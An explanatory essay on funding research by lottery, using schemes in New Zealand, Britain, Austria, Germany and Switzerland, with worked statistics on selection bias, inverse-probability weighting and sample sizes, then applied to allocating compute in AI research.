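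A panel's choices can distort that second kind of evidence. Suppose 200 proposals pass screening and half of them include preliminary data. Half of those with preliminary data and half of those without it have a striking idea, which reviewers notice but databases don't record. A funded proposal with neither advantage succeeds 20 per cent of the time, and each advantage adds 20 percentage points. The panel funds every proposal with preliminary data, and the others only if their idea is striking.

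| Proposals | Success rate if the panel chooses | Success rate if a draw chooses |
|---|---|---|
| With preliminary data | 50% | 50% |
| Without preliminary data | 40% | 30% |

A judge trained on the panel's record would learn that preliminary data add 10 points, which is half the true figure. The panel accepted only the best of the proposals without data, so its record makes proposals without data look better in general than they are.

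### Where funders draw lots

The Health Research Council of New Zealand was the first major funder to allocate research money by lottery, according to Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020), in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*. Since 2013 its Explorer Grants have offered a fixed NZ$150,000 for up to two years. Applicants submit six-page anonymous proposals, and three panel members each vote yes or no on whether the idea is viable and potentially transformative. A spreadsheet assigns a random number to each proposal with at least two yes votes, and the council funds them in numerical order until the money runs out. Seven projects shared just over $1 million in the 2026 round, according to the University of Auckland's *HRC grants $1m plus to health researchers with innovative ideas* (2026).

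The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, began awarding its Small Research Grants partly by lottery in 2022. The grants pay up to £10,000 for direct research expenses. Swain, in *The British Academy is trialling a new fairer method*, explains that they seemed a good place to start because they support innovative ideas and pilot studies. The academy's Fellows check each application against a quality threshold, which about 60 per cent pass, and a draw decides among those. The latest round reported in the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) had more than 1,100 applications. The trial now runs to 2028.

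In the Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme, an international jury picks some proposals for immediate funding and puts others it considers worthy of funding in a pool. The fund's board then draws a similar number of winners from the pool, using sealed letters. It doesn't tell the winners whether the jury or the draw chose them. The programme made 107 awards from 1,135 applications in five calls between 2020 and 2025 (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026, *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program*), so the draw probably decided about 50 of them.

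The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany has tested partial randomisation since 2017 in its Experiment! grants, which support 30 to 50 projects a year from about 500 applications, as *The troubles with peer review for allocating research funding* reports. The Swiss National Science Foundation uses draws to break ties, according to SmartyGrants' *Grants go random to beat bias*. Tie-breaking changes ordinary peer review the least, but it also produces the least data because only tied proposals enter a draw.

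### Results so far

Only the New Zealand scheme seems to have a published comparison of the later work of a draw's winners and losers. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published at 0.95 times the rate of losers (95 per cent interval 0.67 to 1.39) and collected citations at 1.06 times the rate (0.79 to 1.43).

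These intervals are too wide to support firm conclusions. The grants could have cut publications by a third or raised them by more than a third, a range that includes the 7 per cent gain found at the US National Institutes of Health. In an announcement by HERC, a health economics centre at Oxford, co-author Philip Clarke calls the results inconclusive and the study a proof of concept.

The Austrian evaluation compared funded applicants with unfunded ones, most of whom never reached the draw. After the award, the funded group combined fields in more novel ways than the unfunded group. Vingre and colleagues compared changes over time, which removes fixed differences between the groups, but the jury may have picked researchers who were about to start more unusual work anyway. Grant holders also reported €47.5 million in later funding, against €16.3 million from the programme. These figures don't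 show how much of the later funding the grants caused, because they leave out what applicants who lost the draw later raised.

The evaluation also found that funding decisions under the lottery depended more on novelty and less on past citations. A fair draw ignores both. This can explain why citations mattered less, but the greater role of novelty must come from how the jury selected applications for the draw, or from chance in a small sample. Vingre and colleagues call the lottery results only indicative because so few applications reached the draw.

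The British Academy has so far published results on who applies and who wins. The share of applications from researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13 to 19 per cent, and their share of awards rose from 11 to 17 per cent. The academy extended the trial partly because the grants last up to two years, so three years of the trial weren't enough to see what the research produced. Barnett and Clarke are helping to analyse the results, and the scheme will probably provide the next real comparison. For now, CoARA's *Assessment lotteries* is right to describe the effect of lotteries as largely unknown.

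### Weighting outcomes by the chance of selection

A funder that wants to learn from its lotteries has to record each proposal's chance of winning, because that chance can vary a lot. In New Zealand, it depended on how many proposals passed screening and how much money was available.

| Year | Applications | Proposals in the draw | Funded | Chance of winning the draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 116 | 17 | 3 | 18% |
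| 2014 | 24 | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| 2015 | 45 | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| 2016 | 38 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 2017 | 34 | 13 | 11 | 85% |
| 2018 | 60 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2019 | 77 | 24 | 15 | 63% |

Almost half of the 30 losers date from 2013, but only 3 of the 56 winners do. Suppose funding had no effect and every project collected five citations a year. By 2020 the losers would average 23 citations and the winners 15, because the losers' projects were older.

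Inverse-probability weighting corrects this. If e is a proposal's chance of winning and N is the number of proposals in the draws, then

average payoff with funding = (1/N) × sum over winners of payoff / e

average payoff without funding = (1/N) × sum over losers of payoff / (1 − e)

Each of the three winners from 2013 counts as 17/3, or about 5.7, proposals, so together they represent all 17 in that year's draw. With these weights, both groups average 19 citations, which correctly shows no effect. The calculation has to leave out 2016 and 2018 because everyone in the pool won in those years, so there were no losers for comparison.

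The same method works when a funder gives some proposals better odds. Suppose a judge divides 200 eligible proposals into a high-scoring half and a low-scoring half. The laboratory gives each proposal in the first group an 80 per cent chance of funding and each in the second a 20 per cent chance. Funded projects succeed 50 per cent of the time in the first group and 40 per cent in the second, so the laboratory sees 40 successes from 80 projects and 8 from 20, a raw success rate of 48 per cent. Dividing each group's successes by its chance of funding gives 50 and 40, or 90 successes from all 200 proposals, which matches the pool's true average of 45 per cent.

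The laboratory can also estimate how many successes a different selection rule would have produced by multiplying each weight by the proposal's chance of funding under the new rule. An even draw would have funded half of each group, giving an estimated 40 × 0.5 / 0.8 + 8 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 45 successes. To retrain the judge, the laboratory would multiply each funded project's squared error by 1/e, so that rarely chosen kinds of project count as much as they would in an even draw.

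Large weights make these estimates noisy. When the chances of funding are 80 and 20 per cent, 100 funded projects give about as precise an estimate as 64 from an even draw. When the chances are 95 and 5 per cent, they are equivalent to only about 19, because the average depends heavily on five projects that each count as 20.

Weighting can't make up for missing data on proposals that had no chance of being funded. Chen and Oberst (2025) study this problem for medical alert systems in *Just Trial Once*, where a hospital might want to use a past trial to judge an updated model. If the trial's model never raised an alert for patients below a certain risk, the trial can't show what alerts would do for them. Similarly, suppose a laboratory has funded only proposals that score at least 6 and is considering lowering the cutoff to 5. If 10 of its 100 proposals score between 5 and 6, they could add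 anywhere from zero to ten successes. Giving every eligible proposal at least a small chance of funding in every round avoids this gap and lets later evaluators use the data. It also means that a neglected direction can still get another trial.

Chen and Oberst add that results depend on how much people trust the model, so they recommend trials of several models that differ in accuracy. A team might work harder on a direction because a respected judge recommended it, and a trial of only that judge wouldn't show how the team would treat advice from a less accurate one.

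### How many proposals it takes

Suppose 20 per cent of projects succeed without a grant and 30 per cent succeed with one. Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and want an 80 per cent chance of finding one that does. These thresholds correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula:

proposals per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

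So the funder needs about 290 winners and 290 losers. It would need almost 1,100 of each to detect a difference between 20 and 25 per cent.

New Zealand's draws produced 37 winners and 30 losers in the five years when they had losers. A comparison that small would reliably detect an improvement only if grants raised the success rate from 20 to about 51 per cent. At the same pace, the scheme would take about 60 years to reach 580 proposals. The British Academy could come very close to the required size in a single round if 660 applications pass the threshold and a third of them win. However, a grant of at most £10,000 may well change the success rate by less than 10 points.

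Finding out which features predict success costs more, because only funded projects provide the data. Comparing funded projects with and without preliminary data takes about 290 of each, and 580 Explorer Grants would cost NZ$87 million. It is harder still to find out whether funding helps one kind of project more than another, which matters most for choosing between them. Detecting a 10-point difference between two effects takes roughly four times as many proposals as detecting one 10-point effect, or about 2,300 in total. An analyst who tested 20 irrelevant features separately would also have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one that seemed to matter.

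A funder may instead want to know whether a lottery chooses better projects than a panel. Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2024), in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*, describe a possible trial at a British health research programme that would randomly assign fundable applications to a lottery or to the usual panel. To detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations with 90 per cent probability, the trial would need 132 funded projects from each method. If one application in five wins, that means 1,320 applications, which would take an imagined funder with four panels 7.3 years to collect. The final results would arrive around year 17, after the research is done and health services have had time to adopt it.

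Risky research requires even larger samples. Vingre reports in *Funding high-risk research* that citation outcomes varied significantly more among 1000 Ideas projects than among the fund's conventional ones. If the standard deviation is one and a half times as large, detecting the same absolute difference takes 2.25 times as many projects.

Stafford and colleagues suggest that funders pool their data and use "shadow" draws for questions that can be answered quickly. In a shadow draw, the panel still chooses what to fund, and the funder calculates what mix of institutions or applicants a random draw from the same proposals would have produced. This costs almost nothing, but it can't show what the unfunded proposals would have achieved with funding.

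### What a draw can't show

Lotteries provide no evidence about proposals that fail the screening. New Zealand's panels rejected 308 of 394 applications from 2013 to 2019, so the predictions of a judge trained on the winners would be guesses for nearly four-fifths of the applications the council receives. A funder could also give rejected proposals a small chance of funding, but it would have to defend spending public money on work that its reviewers had turned down.

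Winners can also affect losers. Suppose a grant raises a project's chance of success from 20 to 30 per cent, but winners hire away some of the losers' staff, and the losers' success rate falls to 15 per cent. Comparing the two groups would then give an effect of 15 percentage points instead of 10. If winners share useful data or software with losers, the comparison understates the effect. The funder also has to follow every loser, including those who leave research, or it will compare all the winners with only the most persistent losers.

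A lottery may attract different proposals from those a panel would receive. The British Academy's pool of applicants grew by about 70 per cent after it introduced a lottery, and Austrian grant holders told interviewers that they felt more comfortable proposing speculative ideas than in a conventional competition. In New Zealand, however, 69 per cent of the applicants who answered a survey said the lottery hadn't changed how they approached the application, and 75 per cent said it hadn't changed how much time they spent on it. Liu and colleagues think this is because applicants still had to convince a panel first. If a funder trains a judge on lottery results and then replaces the lottery with the judge, applicants can adapt again, and the weights don't correct for that.

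Random funding doesn't make citations a better measure of quality, because the award may still bring attention along with money. The award could also reduce attention if peers dismiss the winner as merely lucky, a risk that Stafford and colleagues list. A funder could avoid this problem by asking reviewers to compare the finished work without knowing who had a grant, though this would take more of the reviewers' time.

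### What reviewers know

The main objection to lotteries is that reviewers know something about which projects will succeed, and a draw discards that knowledge. One New Zealand applicant asked why the council didn't "just use the rank". Of all the survey's respondents, 25 per cent opposed the lottery for Explorer Grants and 37 per cent opposed extending it to other kinds of grant. Self-interest probably affected the answers, because 78 per cent of funded respondents considered the draw acceptable, compared with 44 per cent of those the panel had declined.

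Some evidence supports the objection. In the six-funder study of early-career grants, most of the winners' later advantage came from differences between applicants that the committees had detected, although later committees may simply share the earlier ones' tastes.

Defenders of lotteries reply that reviewers often disagree, and that their scores have been poor predictors of how much funded projects produce. The second point is weak evidence against reviewers, because nearly all funded projects had high scores and there are few low-scoring ones to compare them with. If a funder recorded reviewers' scores but chose projects by lottery, the winners would have a much wider range of scores, and their results would show how well the scores predict success.

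Funders can also randomise while still using most of the reviewers' information. Ten of the New Zealand respondents suggested funding all the outstanding applications and drawing lots among the rest, which is close to what Austria does. But then no outstanding applications are left unfunded for comparison. Funders can avoid this by entering every application in the draw and giving better ones a higher chance. In the earlier example with two groups of 100 proposals, funding only the high-scoring group would produce 50 successes, and an even draw would produce 45. A draw that gave high-scoring proposals an 80 per cent chance and the others 20 per cent would produce 48, so the laboratory would lose two successes but gain evidence about both groups.

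### Random assignment and automated experiments in AI research

AI research allows much cheaper experiments, because researchers can test many ideas in days or weeks and score the results immediately on a benchmark. The unpublished ideas that Wen and colleagues used to test their judge came from work of this kind. In 2025, Chenglei Si and colleagues recruited researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, some from people and some from an AI system.

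Random assignment separates the quality of an idea from the skill of the person who tries it. Suppose strong programmers get any idea to work 40 per cent of the time and others 20 per cent. If the strong programmers mostly volunteered for ideas written by people, those ideas could appear as much as twice as good as the AI system's even if both were equally good. With random assignment, each kind of idea gets a similar mix of programmers.

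Human labour still limits the size of such studies. Each idea in Si and colleagues' study took an average of 103 hours. At that rate, testing 580 ideas would take about 60,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work for one person.

Automated execution removes most of that labour. Trehan and Chopra cite a 2026 study in which Si and colleagues ran AI-generated ideas as experiments on graphics processors and used the results to improve later ideas. But a system that improves ideas this way favours whatever has already worked, so its record can have the same gaps as a laboratory's. If it tries ten variants of each early success and none of the early failures, a judge trained on its results will learn little about the failures. To avoid this, the system would need to assign some runs at random and record the probability of every choice.

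Execution quality matters as much as the number of runs. If an automated system ruined half of all good ideas through coding mistakes, success rates of 20 and 30 per cent would appear as 10 and 15 per cent, and each group would need about 680 ideas instead of 290. More runs can't correct for mistakes that depend on the kind of idea, because ideas that are hard to program would look like bad ideas. The agents that dropped their most ambitious hypotheses after small, weak tests suggest that this was a real danger in mid-2026.

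Automated tests also need a measurable goal. A laboratory could choose at random from 3,000 ways to train a small model, but it couldn't learn as quickly whether to spend five years on proof checking.

### Reserving compute for random choice

Suppose a laboratory runs projects of equal size. Its judge chooses nine-tenths of them, and the laboratory draws the rest at random from all eligible proposals. If 30 per cent of the judge's choices and 20 per cent of the random ones succeed, the laboratory needs about 144 random projects and 1,296 chosen by the judge to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level. It needs fewer random projects because the judge's group is so large. With two groups of equal size, it would need about 290 projects in each.

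| Projects a year | Random projects a year | Successes given up a year | Time to detect the judge's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 14 years |
| 3,000 | 300 | 30 | 6 months |

In both cases, the laboratory gives up about 14 successes to get its answer. This loss is the number of random projects multiplied by the judge's advantage, so a laboratory with a useless judge would lose nothing by finding that out. The laboratory with 100 projects a year has a more serious problem, because the judge and the field will both have changed long before the 14 years are over.

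The random projects can also help separate merit from feedback. Their scores did not affect whether they got compute, so if high scorers still do better, the scores probably partly reflect merit. To measure what compute adds, the laboratory could give twice the usual amount to half of the random projects, chosen by lot. To see whether a high score makes people work harder, it could hide the scores from a random half of the teams. Each comparison would need about 580 random projects, roughly two years' worth at the larger laboratory, to detect a difference between success rates of 20 and 30 per cent.

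If the new data raised the success rate of the judge's choices only from 30 to 32 per cent, the larger laboratory would gain 54 successes a year across 2,700 projects, more than the 30 it gives up by randomising. This assumes that results from small experiments also hold for large ones, which the laboratory would have to check with a few expensive projects. It could give up fewer successes by drawing lots only among proposals that the judge scores almost equally, as the Swiss fund does with ties, but it would then learn very little about the directions the judge ranks far below the rest.
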